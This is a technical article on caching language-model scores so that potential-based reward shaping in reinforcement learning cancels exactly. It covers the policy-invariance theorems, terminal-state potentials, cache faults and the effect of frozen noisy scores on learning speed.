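# Caching language-model scores so that potential-based reward shaping cancels exactly

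## Why shaping needs one fixed score per state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, such as its square in a maze or the pose of a robot arm, and takes an action. It then receives a number, the reward, along with the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent looks for an optimal policy, which is one with the highest expected discounted return. The discounted return is the sum r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … of the rewards the agent collects, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

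Many tasks have sparse rewards. For example, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) studies simulated robot tasks where the reward is 1 for reaching a goal state and 0 for every other move. All failed attempts have the same return, so the reward gives the agent no guidance until it reaches the goal by chance, and even then it must work out which of its moves mattered. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way.

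Careless shaping can change the task. Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts the standard example in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for making progress on a simulated bicycle, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly. Rewards designed by language models carry the same risk. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus given at every step can favor longer trajectories or delayed termination.

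### The shaping term and how it cancels

Potential-based reward shaping takes back, when the agent leaves a state, what it paid when the agent arrived. It starts from a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that says how promising the state is. For a move from state s to state s', the agent receives the ordinary reward plus the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Discounting these terms and adding them up over a trajectory s_0, s_1, …, s_T gives

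Σ (t = 0 to T−1) γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

Every state between the first and the last enters the sum twice, as +γ^t Φ(s_t) on arrival and as −γ^t Φ(s_t) on departure, so the sum telescopes. Of the two terms left, −Φ(s_0) depends only on where the agent started, which no policy can influence, and γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero if the task never ends and Φ is bounded. In that case, every policy that starts in s_0 collects the same total from shaping, −Φ(s_0). Single moves around a loop may still earn positive shaping terms, but looping earns the agent no more total shaping reward than any other behavior.

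Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that, in a discounted task, adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any function Φ. This property is called policy invariance. The value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and behaves optimally afterwards. As Bahrpeyma explains, shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions does not change.

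The theorem also has a converse. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* shows that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling by a positive factor may produce suboptimal policies unless one knows more about the task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthened this converse by showing that potential-based terms remain the only safe additive shaping even if one demands invariance for a much smaller set of environments. Shaping terms that depart from the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) therefore have no general guarantee of preserving optimal policies.

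Invariance means that shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, but it doesn't guarantee that a learner finds one quickly. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, tested a learned, language-based reward in three rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Their baseline agent succeeded in every run. When they added the language reward, it succeeded in only 16.7% of runs, even though they had argued that rewards of this type are approximately potential-based and don't change the optimal policy. They attribute the drop to the agent being rewarded for behavior that only partly matched the instructions.

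### Terminal states have potential zero

Episodes that end need one more rule, because the term γ^T Φ(s_T) no longer vanishes and the agent's choices affect which s_T it reaches. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample in which the agent can move from one state to an ending with reward 0 or an ending with reward 100. If the zero-reward ending has a potential of 1000 and the other has a potential of 10, the shaped rewards become 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the zero-reward ending for any γ above 10/99 (about 0.1).

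An earlier proposal was to set the shaping term of the final move to zero. Grześ points out that this fails because the states just before the endings can have the same uneven potentials. The remedy is to set the potential itself to zero at the state where the trajectory stops. The last shaping term is then −Φ(s_{T−1}), and the shaping terms sum to −Φ(s_0) for every episode. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that each transition subtracts the potential the previous one added, but no transition follows the last one to subtract the potential it added.

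The final state's potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts an episode short. The zero applies only in the episode that ends there. If another episode passes through the same state, Grześ allows the state its ordinary potential.

### What happens when a language model supplies the potential

The theorem does not require Φ to be accurate, so a language model is an attractive source for it. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) give their prompt for this in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*. They tell the model that it is a "progress estimator" and ask it to return only a single number between 0 and 1 for how close the agent is to completing a subgoal. The prompt then gives the subgoal and a short description of the state, and ends with "Score:". In a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, the subgoal might be "pick up the key" and the state description might be "the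 agent is in the left room, facing the wall, with the key two squares behind it". The model might answer 0.6.

Hounwanou and colleagues argue that such scores can be arbitrarily wrong at any state without changing the optimal policies. They checked this on a three-state task where the best policy reaches the goal in two moves, and that policy stayed the best under all four potentials they tried. With a potential of 1 everywhere, including the terminal state, its value fell from 0.90 to 0.71 because shaping subtracted 1 at the start and added 0.81 at the end. Their proof covers tasks that never end, where the second term vanishes, but it does not vanish in this task. A potential of −3 everywhere would have changed the best policy. Each move would then earn 0.3 in shaping, so staying in the first state forever would be worth 2.0 and finishing only 1.47. If the terminal state's potential were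 zero instead, finishing would be worth 3.9 and would again be the better choice.

The larger difficulty is that the theorem requires a function that gives each state one number, and an evaluator (the model together with its prompt and sampling settings) may not do that. A language model samples its answers, so the same prompt can produce 0.6 on one call and 0.7 on the next. Hosted models sometimes vary even at temperature zero, which is meant to turn sampling off.

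In a direct implementation, this variation can enter at every step. To compute γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the program calls the evaluator once for s' and once for s, then calls it again for s' on the following move. Hounwanou and colleagues estimate roughly two calls per step for their system. Training would have taken weeks on the ordinary processors they had, so they switched shaping off in their training runs, and those runs don't show how live scores behave. They list a bounded score among the conditions for their proof and warn about noise that violates the bounds, but scores can stay between 0 and 1 on every call and still fail to cancel.

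Write A_t for the arrival score, the draw used for state s_t when the agent enters it, and D_t for the departure score, the draw used when the agent leaves. The summed shaping terms become

γ^T A_T − D_0 + Σ (t = 1 to T−1) γ^t (A_t − D_t).

The two outer terms are the old result, with A_T equal to zero at a terminal state. The sum on the right is the residual, with one term for every intermediate state the agent visits. It is zero for every possible trajectory only if the arrival and departure scores agree at each visit.

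To see the residual's effect, suppose the agent goes from state A to state B and back, with γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0.4 and Φ(B) = 0.6.

| | B scores 0.6 both times | B scores 0.7 on arrival, 0.5 on departure |
|---|---|---|
| A→B | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.14 | 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.23 |
| B→A, discounted by 0.9 | 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.4 − 0.6) = −0.216 | 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.4 − 0.5) = −0.126 |
| Sum | −0.076 | +0.104 |

With one score for B, going from A to B and back earns a shaping reward of −0.076 but leaves the agent's total unchanged. Without the detour, shaping from A onward totals −0.4. After the detour, that −0.4 is discounted over two steps to −0.324, and adding the −0.076 gives −0.4 again. With two scores for B, the loop's reward is 0.18 higher than it should be. If the gap recurs on every visit, looping forever adds 0.18/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.95. If the agent could instead get a reward of 1 at the goal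 on its third move from A, by a route that avoids B, that reward would be worth only 0.81 after discounting, so the agent does better to keep circling, as the bicycle did.

### Random noise and systematic gaps

How much harm the residual does depends on whether A_t and D_t differ only by chance. Suppose that both are independent draws with the same mean μ(s), and that the agent does not see the scores before it acts. The expected shaping term for a move is then γμ(s') − μ(s), which is potential-based shaping with μ as the potential. The optimal policies do not change, at least for an agent that maximizes expected return, and the residual averages to zero over many episodes.

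The residual can be large in any single episode. If each draw has a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference A_t − D_t has a variance of 0.02. Over 100 steps at γ = 0.99, the discounted variances add up to 0.85, which gives the residual a standard deviation of about 0.92. In a task whose only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, that is nearly as large as the entire signal. A learner that compares whole-episode returns would have to average about 85 episodes to bring the noise down to 0.1. For learners that update from one transition at a time, the noise is smaller, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 per shaping term, but it affects every step. Shaping is meant to reduce the amount of experience a learner needs, and this noise can easily increase it instead.

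More data does not remove a systematic gap. Suppose arrival scores exceed departure scores by 0.05 on average, in every state. At γ = 0.99, an agent that never stops collects up to 0.05 × 0.99/0.01 = 4.95 from the residual, against a goal reward of 1. A gap of about 0.01 is enough to make endless wandering worth as much as a goal one move away, and reading a few dozen scores would not reveal a difference that small. If departure scores are higher instead, each visit reduces the agent's return, so ending the episode early, in any state, becomes attractive. If the gap varies from state to state, it draws the agent toward the states where it is largest.

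Sampling noise alone does not normally create such a gap, because both draws come from the same distribution. The gap arises when the two calls use different prompts. This can happen if the prompt mentions the agent's last action, which is known when the agent arrives but may be missing or different by the time it leaves.

The published algorithm of Hounwanou and colleagues contains a subtler case. It computes the shaping term for a move under the current subgoal, and only then checks whether the agent has completed that subgoal and should move to the next. The state in which the agent picks up the key gets its arrival score for "pick up the key", perhaps 1.0, and its departure score for "unlock the door", perhaps 0.2. The difference of 0.8 stays in the return as a bonus for finishing a subgoal. The proof treats the shaping terms as telescoping over pairs of state and subgoal, but they do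 so only while the subgoal stays the same. The three-state check used one fixed table of potentials, so it could not reveal the problem. The bonus may be harmless when the subgoals are sensible, but the theorem does not cover it, and because the algorithm also asks the model for fresh subgoals at regular intervals, there may be no limit to the number of bonuses. The fix is to update the subgoal first and then score the arrival under the new one.

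*A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang et al., 2023), a paper on language-based rewards, touches on this requirement in an appendix. It explains that the usual "look-ahead" term, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), assumes a deterministic and stable potential, whereas the paper's reward function changes with every training iteration. The appendix discusses these model updates but not sampling noise. The paper instead uses a "look-back" term, which takes the potential of the current state and action and subtracts the previous pair's potential divided by γ. This probably does not avoid the problem, because in the paper's own derivation each potential is added once and subtracted one step later, and the two cancel only if they have the same value.

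Cancellation does not, however, require a stable score. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, observed that the existing proofs assumed a state's potential never changes, and they relaxed that assumption. In the version of their theorem that Bahrpeyma gives, the potential may change at every step, as long as the score added when the agent enters a state is the score subtracted when it leaves. Keeping one score for each visit is therefore enough, but keeping one score per state for the whole of training also provides the fixed function Φ that the 1999 theorem assumes.

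## Building the cache, and what it guarantees

A per-state cache is a table that holds one score for each state, and the program never changes an entry. The first time the agent reaches a state, the program gets a score from the evaluator and stores it in the table. On every later visit, the program reads the stored score.

### The lookup procedure

In pseudocode, the lookup is:

```
function potential(state, final):
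    if final:
        return 0
    key = make_key(state)
    if key is in table:
        return table[key]
    answer = call_evaluator(state)
    score = parse_and_bound(answer)
    return table.insert_if_absent(key, score)
```

The flag `final` comes from the environment and is true whenever the episode ends in this state, including at a time limit. The program checks it first and doesn't write the zero into the table, because the zero applies only to that episode. The function `make_key` determines which states share a score. For now, we assume every state has its own key. In a system with subgoals, "state" means the environment's state together with the current subgoal.

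The function `parse_and_bound` finds the number in the evaluator's answer and forces it into a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. This keeps Φ bounded, as the theorem requires for tasks that never end. The top of the range also affects learning. The shaping reward for the last move of an episode is −Φ(s_{T−1}), so a goal reward of 1 shrinks to 1 − Φ(s_{T−1}), which is 0 if the state just before the goal scores 1. Müller and Kudenko therefore keep their potential below 0.9, so that the reward for reaching the goal is always at least 0.1.

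The last line stores the new score only if the table still has no entry for that key, then returns the score in the table. With one worker this is ordinary storage, but with several it prevents a fault described below.

The training loop looks up one state per move and carries each arrival score over to the departure:

```
score_here = potential(start_state, final=False)
for each move:
    next_state, reward, final = environment.step(action)
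    score_next = potential(next_state, final)
    shaped_reward = reward + gamma * score_next - score_here
    score_here = score_next
```

`gamma` has to equal the learner's discount factor. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a model of output length as a potential for training language models, lists this among the conditions for cancellation. If the loop used 1 while the learner used 0.99, every move would leave 0.01 × Φ(s') uncancelled. An agent that moved forever among states scored 0.6 would collect a discounted total of 0.6 from this error.

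### Why the stored scores form a fixed function

Suppose the program never changes or deletes an entry. The first lookup to finish for a state s leaves a number in the table, and every lookup of s returns that number. Call it Φ(s). For states the agent never reaches, let Φ(s) be any number in the range. Every state now has exactly one number, and each score in the shaping terms is either Φ(s) or the zero of a final state. At each intermediate visit, the arrival and departure scores are therefore equal:

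A_t − D_t = Φ(s_t) − Φ(s_t) = 0.

Every term of the residual is zero, and an episode's shaping terms add up to −Φ(s_0). This is the case Ng, Harada and Russell analyzed, so shaping doesn't change the set of optimal policies.

The argument holds however wrong the scores are, even if the model's answers are malformed. Hounwanou and colleagues warn that shaping is no longer strictly potential-based if more than about 1% of the evaluator's answers are malformed or out of range. With a cache, that percentage does not affect invariance. If the model answers 7, the program stores 1, which may be a poor score, but the same score is used when the agent enters the state and when it leaves.

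The table is empty when training starts and fills up in an order that depends on the agent's behavior, so there may seem to be no complete function for the theorem to apply to. Researchers in probabilistic programming, where programs describe probability models, faced the same problem years earlier.

A per-state cache memoizes the evaluator, which means it stores the score for each state and returns that score when the state recurs. Memoizing an ordinary function only saves time, but Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Church*, which introduced a programming language for probability models, that memoizing a random function changes its meaning. Two flips of a fair coin agree half the time, but two calls to a memoized flip always agree. The online textbook chapter *Generative models* illustrates the language's memoization operator, `mem`, with a function that picks a person's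 eye color at random. Bob's eyes may be blue on one call and brown on the next unless the function is wrapped in `mem`, which keeps the first color picked.

The formal definition of memoization answers the objection. Goodman and colleagues define a memoized function as if the program had drawn a value for every possible input when it created the function. In practice, the program draws each value the first time the function is called with that input, but the values have the same probabilities either way. We can therefore treat the whole potential as fixed before training begins, with the agent's path determining only which of its values are revealed. The 1999 theorem then applies to whichever potential was drawn. A second training run that starts with an empty table will draw a different potential. The optimal policies will be the same, but the learning speed may differ.

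This equivalence assumes that each draw depends on the state alone. If the prompt also mentions the agent's last action, the stored score depends on how the agent first reached the state. The shaping terms still cancel, because cancellation requires only that the score stay the same once it is stored.

### Fresh draws, per-visit reuse and the cache

The table compares the cache with the two simpler rules.

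| | Fresh draw at every call | Per-visit reuse | Per-state cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on leaving a state | A new draw | The draw from arrival | The stored score |
| Residual in one trajectory | Usually not zero | Zero | Zero |
| Shaping term when the same move recurs | Varies | Varies | Identical |
| Optimal policies | Unchanged if arrival and departure draws have the same mean and the agent doesn't see them | Unchanged | Unchanged |
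| Evaluator calls | About two per move | About one per move | One per distinct state |

Per-visit reuse sets D_t equal to A_t at every visit, which removes the residual without any table. In the earlier loop from A to B and back, with γ = 0.9, the evaluator might score A at 0.4, B at 0.7, and A at 0.5 on the return. The first move earns 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.23, and the second, after discounting, earns 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.7) = −0.225, for a total of 0.005. When the agent next leaves A, the program subtracts the 0.5, which discounting over two steps reduces to 0.405. This brings the total to −0.4, because the score for B and the second score for A have both cancelled.

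Over a whole episode, the shaping terms add up to minus the score drawn for the start state, and the program draws that score before the agent acts. This holds even if the agent can see the scores, a case that the averaging argument for fresh draws does not cover.

Per-visit reuse is therefore enough for a program that only needs optimal policies to stay unchanged. The cache also keeps scores consistent between visits, which matters most for learners that update from one move at a time. Q-learning, for example, adjusts its estimate for an action using a single move, its reward and the next state. This combines an arrival at a state on one visit with a departure from it on another, and under per-visit reuse those two visits have different scores for that state.

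Without a cache, if each draw has a standard deviation of 0.1, the shaping term for the move from A to B averages 0.14 with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The learner would have to see that move about 90 times before the average settled to within a tenth of its true value. With a cache, the term is the same every time, although the stored score may differ noticeably from the evaluator's average.

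Sharing one cache among parallel workers also keeps their rewards consistent and avoids scoring the same state repeatedly. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) trained agents on the dungeon game NetHack with 480 copies of the game running at once. If each copy kept its own cache, the shaping terms would still cancel within each episode, but a learner that pooled the experience would receive up to 480 different rewards for the same move, and the evaluator might have to score a common state 480 times.

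### How many calls the cache saves

In a run of 10,000 episodes with 100 moves each, the program using fresh draws scores two states per move, except that the final state of each episode needs no call. That makes 199 calls per episode and 1,990,000 in all. Per-visit reuse needs one call for each visit to a non-final state, or 1,000,000 in all. If the environment has 5,000 distinct non-final states, the cache needs at most 5,000 calls. At one second per call, made one after another, the three rules take 23 days, 11.6 days and at most 83 minutes.

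The pilot study by Hounwanou and colleagues, which had to do without shaping, is a more realistic case. Each training run lasted 30,000 steps in a small grid world, so shaping with two calls per step would have required 60,000 calls. The study's 92 planning calls took 1.32 hours, or about 52 seconds each. At that speed, 60,000 calls would take 36 days, though a score is shorter than a plan and should take less time to generate. If the agent met 1,000 distinct states, a cache would cut the total to about 14 hours.

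That estimate assumes that the subgoal stays the same. In the pilot, the program requested a new plan about every 1,000 steps, and a state's score for "go to the key" can't be reused once the subgoal is "unlock the door". If each new plan words its subgoals differently, the program can use its scores for only about 1,000 steps before it has to get new ones. This kind of system would benefit from a short, fixed list of subgoals.

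In general, if the agent makes N visits to non-final states and K of those states are distinct, the table's hit rate, the share of lookups it answers, is 1 − K/N. The hit rate is 99.5% in the first example, but published figures for caches of language-model output are lower. *Cache-Efficient Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with LLM-Derived Priors* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes a cache of a language model's action suggestions and reports hit rates of 78% to 82% and 3.8 to 4.7 times fewer queries. That cache also counts a sufficiently similar state as a hit, so a table that required exact matches would probably have a lower hit rate on the same tasks.

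*AgenticCache* (2026), which stores plans for agents in simulated physical environments, reports hit rates of at least 73% on one benchmark but only 39% to 46% on a cooking task where plans vary more. At those lower rates, the cache avoids less than half the calls, and each remaining call took 9 to 29 seconds on the simulator that includes the cooking task.

States rarely recur if they contain continuous measurements, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, or if the environment generates new levels for every episode. A step counter in the state description also prevents recurrence within an episode by making every description unique. In these cases K is nearly as large as N, and caching requires about as many calls as per-visit reuse. Cancellation still holds, but a single variable holding the previous score would work nearly as well as the table.

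A trained model is more useful in such tasks. Müller and Kudenko have a vision-language model compare pairs of camera images of robots, then train a network on its preferences. The network gives the same number for the same image as long as its weights stay fixed, and it can score images that the vision-language model never saw. Zheng and colleagues compared a lookup table with a trained model, though for ordinary reward bonuses and not for potentials. When they kept only 1% of the language model's labels, the agent that used the table did much worse, while an agent whose bonus came from a classifier trained on the labels did about as well as before.

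### Faults that undo the guarantee

The proof assumes that cache entries never change, but several common programming habits break that assumption. The training loop above saves the score from when the agent enters a state and reuses it when the agent leaves, so a changed entry can't leave a residual within an episode, although it does make the shaping term differ between visits. Many programs instead look up the scores of both states on every move. This gives the same result if entries never change, but if an entry changes while the agent is in that state, the residual returns.

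Suppose two workers reach a new state at nearly the same moment. Neither finds a cached score, so both call the evaluator. The first receives 0.6 and stores it, then the second receives 0.7 and overwrites it. The first worker used 0.6 when it entered the state, but if it looks the state up again, it will use 0.7 when it leaves.

Python's built-in caching tools do not prevent this. *cache() and lru_cache() do not have a "call once" guarantee*, a correction to the official Python documentation, explains that the cache's data structure stays coherent when several threads use it, but that the function may run more than once if a second call comes before the first has finished. This only wastes work if the function is deterministic, but with an evaluator the two calls may return different numbers.

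The last line of the lookup procedure fixes this. The second worker finds that the table already has an entry, discards its own 0.7 and uses the stored 0.6. The program must perform the check and the insertion as one indivisible operation, which most databases support. A lock on each key would also prevent the wasted call, but the cache is correct without one.

**Eviction.** Many caches have a size limit and delete the least recently used entry when full. If the agent returns to a deleted state, the program scores it again and may get a different number. Shihab and colleagues use this kind of cache, with 100 to 1,000 entries, and also refresh old entries. This is reasonable for their action suggestions, which don't have to cancel.

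With one worker, the cache rarely deletes a state's score between the agent's arrival and its departure, because the agent's current state is among the most recently used. If 480 workers shared a table of 100 entries, this would happen constantly, since the other workers could look up hundreds of states before one agent made its next move. The replacement score comes from the same evaluator, so the errors average out over time, but they bring back the noise that the cache was meant to remove.

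The cache seldom grows large enough to require deleting entries. Each entry takes 40 bytes, 32 for the hash and 8 for the score, so ten million states need about 400 megabytes plus overhead. Entries are more likely to be lost when the program restarts after a crash, so it should save each new score to disk before using it and load the file when training resumes.

**Failed parses.** The evaluator may reply "The agent is getting close" and give no number. Returning 0 without storing it, then asking again next time, can penalize the agent for entering new states, when the purpose of shaping is to help it explore. Suppose the agent gets this temporary 0 on arriving in a new state, and a second call on departure returns 0.7, which the program stores. If the program looks up both states in each transition, it has now penalized the agent by 0.7, before discounting, for entering the state. The opposite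 error can't occur, because the program stops calling the evaluator once it has a score, so these errors don't average out.

It is better to retry a few times within the same lookup and then permanently store a fallback score, such as 0.5. The fallback gives the agent little information about that state, but any fixed score preserves the optimal policies. Developers can check a log of these cases to see whether the prompt needs work.

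**Several stored answers.** Saving the evaluator's answers does not guarantee exact cancellation if the program can return a different saved answer each time a state comes up. *LaGR-SEQ* (Karimpanal, Semage and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to complete patterns, such as the order in which a robot should stack colored cubes. It saved the answers in a file to avoid paying for repeated questions, and the project spent US$109.42 on queries in total. When the model's temperature was above zero, it stored ten answers for each state and picked one whenever the state came up again. This keeps some of the model's variety, which makes sense for suggested solutions.

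The same design would not work for potentials. If the program picked one of ten stored scores at random for the arrival and again for the departure, the two would often differ. The difference between two fresh draws, each with variance σ², has variance 2σ², and the difference between two random picks from ten stored draws has variance 1.8σ² on average. The store would therefore eliminate most of the calls but only a tenth of the variance. For the potentials to cancel, the program has to reduce the ten scores to one number once and use that number from then on.

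Church has an operator, `DPmem`, that covers the range between these designs. On each call it either reuses an earlier value or draws a new one, and a parameter controls how often it draws. At zero it is the same as `mem`, and this is the only setting that guarantees that potentials cancel. At 1, the second call for a state draws a new value half the time, and at infinity every call draws a new value.

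ONI, the NetHack system of Zheng and colleagues, is designed to replace default values later. A language model labels messages from the game as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0) for making progress, and a hash table stores the labels. The 480 games together make about 30,000 moves per second, while the model labels about 12 messages per second. At that rate, labeling all two billion steps of a training run would take more than five years, so the games continue without waiting for labels. A message without a label counts as 0 and goes into a queue, and its value may change to 1 when the label arrives.

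ONI adds these labels directly to the reward, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.5 depending on the task. No later term subtracts them, so ONI would have no guarantee of policy invariance even if the table never changed. It instead limits repeated collection by dividing each label by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. A helpful message earns 1, then 1/8, then 1/27, and never more than about 1.2 in total before weighting. On the three sparse-reward tasks, agents that received only the game's own reward failed completely, and agents using the table did significantly better.

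If a program used the same table for potentials and looked up both states on every move, a label that arrived during a visit would cause an error. The agent would enter the state at 0 and leave it at 1, losing a full point, before discounting, for reaching a state that the model labels helpful. A label that arrives between visits causes no error, because the two lookups for each visit still agree. If the program saves the score it used when the agent entered a state and reuses it when the agent leaves, it can use a slow evaluator of this kind and still have exact cancellation within every episode. The potential still changes as labels come in, so the guarantee comes from Devlin and Kudenko's theorem on changing potentials, not from the 1999 result for fixed ones.

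## What it costs to freeze one noisy score, and how to store a better one

A cache makes the shaping terms cancel by keeping whatever number the evaluator happened to return first, and that number may be a poor one. Write the stored score of a state as

Φ(s) = μ(s) + ε(s),

where μ(s) is the average score the evaluator would give the state over many calls, and ε(s) is the amount by which the stored draw missed that average. We can call ε(s) the frozen error, because it stays the same for the whole of training.

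Suppose, as before, that one draw has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the program drew a fresh score at every visit, the average error over 100 visits would typically be about 0.01. With a cache, every visit reuses the same error, typically around 0.1. Frozen errors can't change which policies are optimal, since the theorem allows any fixed function, but they can slow learning.

The evaluator's average can also be wrong. A model may consistently rate a dead end above the corridor that leads to the goal, and drawing more scores from that model will only estimate the wrong average more precisely. Most of the remedies below bring the stored score closer to μ(s), so they help only as far as μ(s) is a useful guide.

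### A potential acts as a set of starting values

Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values, where Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After a move to state s' with reward r, the learner computes a target, r + γ max Q(s', a'), and shifts Q(s, a) toward it by a fraction of the difference, the learning rate α. Programmers often start every Q-value at zero.

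Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on this learner as adding Φ(s) to the starting value of every action in state s and leaving the reward unchanged. For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1 might move from state A, where Φ(A) = 0.4, to state B, where Φ(B) = 0.6, and receive a reward of 0.

- A learner that starts at zero and receives shaping has a target of 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.14. Its value for the move rises from 0 to 0.014.
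- A learner that starts at the potentials and receives no shaping has a target of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Its value rises from 0.4 to 0.414.

Both values rise by 0.014, and every later update also changes them by equal amounts. The second learner's target is higher by γΦ(s'), and its current value is higher by Φ(s). The difference, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), is exactly the shaping term that the first learner receives, so the two corrections are equal and the gap between the tables stays at Φ(s).

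The proof assumes that both learners see the same sequence of moves and use the same learning rate. They will also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values within a state, because Φ(s) shifts all of those values equally. This covers the usual rules, including ε-greedy, which takes the action with the highest Q-value except when it occasionally picks at random. Müller and Kudenko note in their 2025 paper that the equivalence fails if the potential changes during training. It therefore holds for a per-state cache but not for per-visit reuse.

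For environments with discrete states, Wiewiora advised setting the starting values and skipping the shaping terms. A program with a Q-table could do this by writing the evaluator's score into the table the first time the agent reaches a state. Like the cache, this takes one call per state, but there are no shaping terms to cancel.

The advice is harder to follow when a neural network replaces the table. Nobody can set a network's starting values state by state, and its values for unvisited states shift as it trains on other states. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict, and cites proofs that some forms of shaping speed up learners that build a model of their environment. For deep learners, the equivalence is most useful as a guide to what a potential does early in training.

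### What a frozen error does to learning

By this equivalence, an error in a frozen score is an error in the starting values. It shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it has no immediate effect on what the agent does there. It affects the previous move, when the agent decides whether to go to that state.

Suppose two neighboring states should both score 0.5, but the table holds 0.8 for one of them. After trying both moves once, the agent prefers the move to the overrated state. Each visit there corrects one of that state's Q-values. At a learning rate of 0.1, each update removes a tenth of the remaining error, so with a correct target an overestimate of 0.3 shrinks to 0.3 × 0.9ⁿ after n updates and falls below 0.05 after 18. The target for entering a state uses the highest Q-value there, so the Q-values of all its actions have to come down. With four actions,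 correcting one bad score takes 72 updates, or more if the neighboring states have errors of their own, because the targets are also wrong.

An error of 0.3 is three standard deviations, so a table of 1,000 states would contain one or two overestimates of that size.

Underestimates can be worse than overestimates because the agent avoids an underrated state and so gets little of the experience that would correct its value. It visits an overrated state often and soon corrects it. If the agent explores at random 5% of the time and has four actions, it will take a particular unfavored action about once in 80 choices. Wiewiora cites Koenig and Simmons (1996), who analyzed goal-reaching tasks and found that starting values below the optimum can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments with optimistic starting values,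 the time grows only polynomially.

None of this changes the optimum in the long run. Q-learning with a table converges to the correct values from any starting point, provided the agent keeps trying every action and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable rate.

The three-state check by Hounwanou and colleagues illustrates how large the errors can be. They computed the values of all four deterministic policies under each potential. One potential had values 10 to 20 times the size of the task's reward. It moved the best policy's value from 0.90 to −5.05, but that policy still ranked first. The check involved no learning, so it didn't measure how long an agent would need to overcome such a potential. At a learning rate of 0.1, an error of 10 takes 51 correct updates per action to fall below 0.05.

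The value of 0.71 for a potential of 1 everywhere includes a nonzero terminal potential. With a terminal potential of zero, it would be −0.10.

### How often noise reverses a ranking

A potential guides the agent through the differences between neighboring states' scores, which are often small compared with the noise. Suppose moving one square closer to the goal raises the evaluator's average score by 0.05, and each stored score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two stored scores then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. The true difference is about 0.35 of that standard deviation, so the table has about a 36% chance of ranking the two states in the wrong order.

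If the program stores the mean of n draws, the error shrinks by a factor of √n. The ranking is wrong 16% of the time with 8 draws and 8% of the time with 16. Getting below 1% takes 44 draws.

A corridor of ten squares has nine steps toward the goal. With one draw per state, the table on average gets about three of those steps backwards, scoring the square farther from the goal higher than the nearer one. This falls to 1.4 steps with 8 draws and 0.7 with 16. The agent can still reach the goal, but the shaping reward discourages progress at each reversed step until the environment's own reward and random exploration eventually correct the agent's values.

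Distant states are much easier to rank. If two states differ in score by 0.3, ranking them from a single draw each gives the wrong order less than 2% of the time. A noisy table can therefore guide the agent toward the right part of the environment while being unreliable for choosing the next move.

### The highest stored scores are probably inflated

A state can have a high stored score because it's promising or because its draw was lucky, and lucky draws are overrepresented at the top of the table. Suppose the evaluator's average scores for 1,000 states have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise in one draw has the same standard deviation. The highest stored score will be about 0.96 on average, but the evaluator's average for that state will be only about 0.73. If the program stores the mean of 16 draws for each state, these figures become about 0.83 and 0.81.

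Noise in a stored score matters because the agent seeks out high potentials. Among four equally good neighbors, the one with the highest stored score is overestimated by about 0.1 on average, so even local choices favor overestimates. With per-visit reuse, an overestimate disappears at the next visit, but a cached one keeps attracting the agent until the learner has corrected its Q-values.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the same statistical effect in prompt optimization. In its main experiments, a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and a program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test items. The program scored each instruction once on each item and cached the result, so an instruction that scored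 too high by chance kept that score.

By the end, the score on the reused items exceeded the accuracy on 600 separate items by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The luck came mostly from having few items, not from variation between calls. Because the experiments involved no shaping or reinforcement learning agent, they show how strongly selection inflates cached scores, but not how much this slows a shaped learner. An agent also keeps receiving the task's real reward, a source of correction that the prompt loops lacked.

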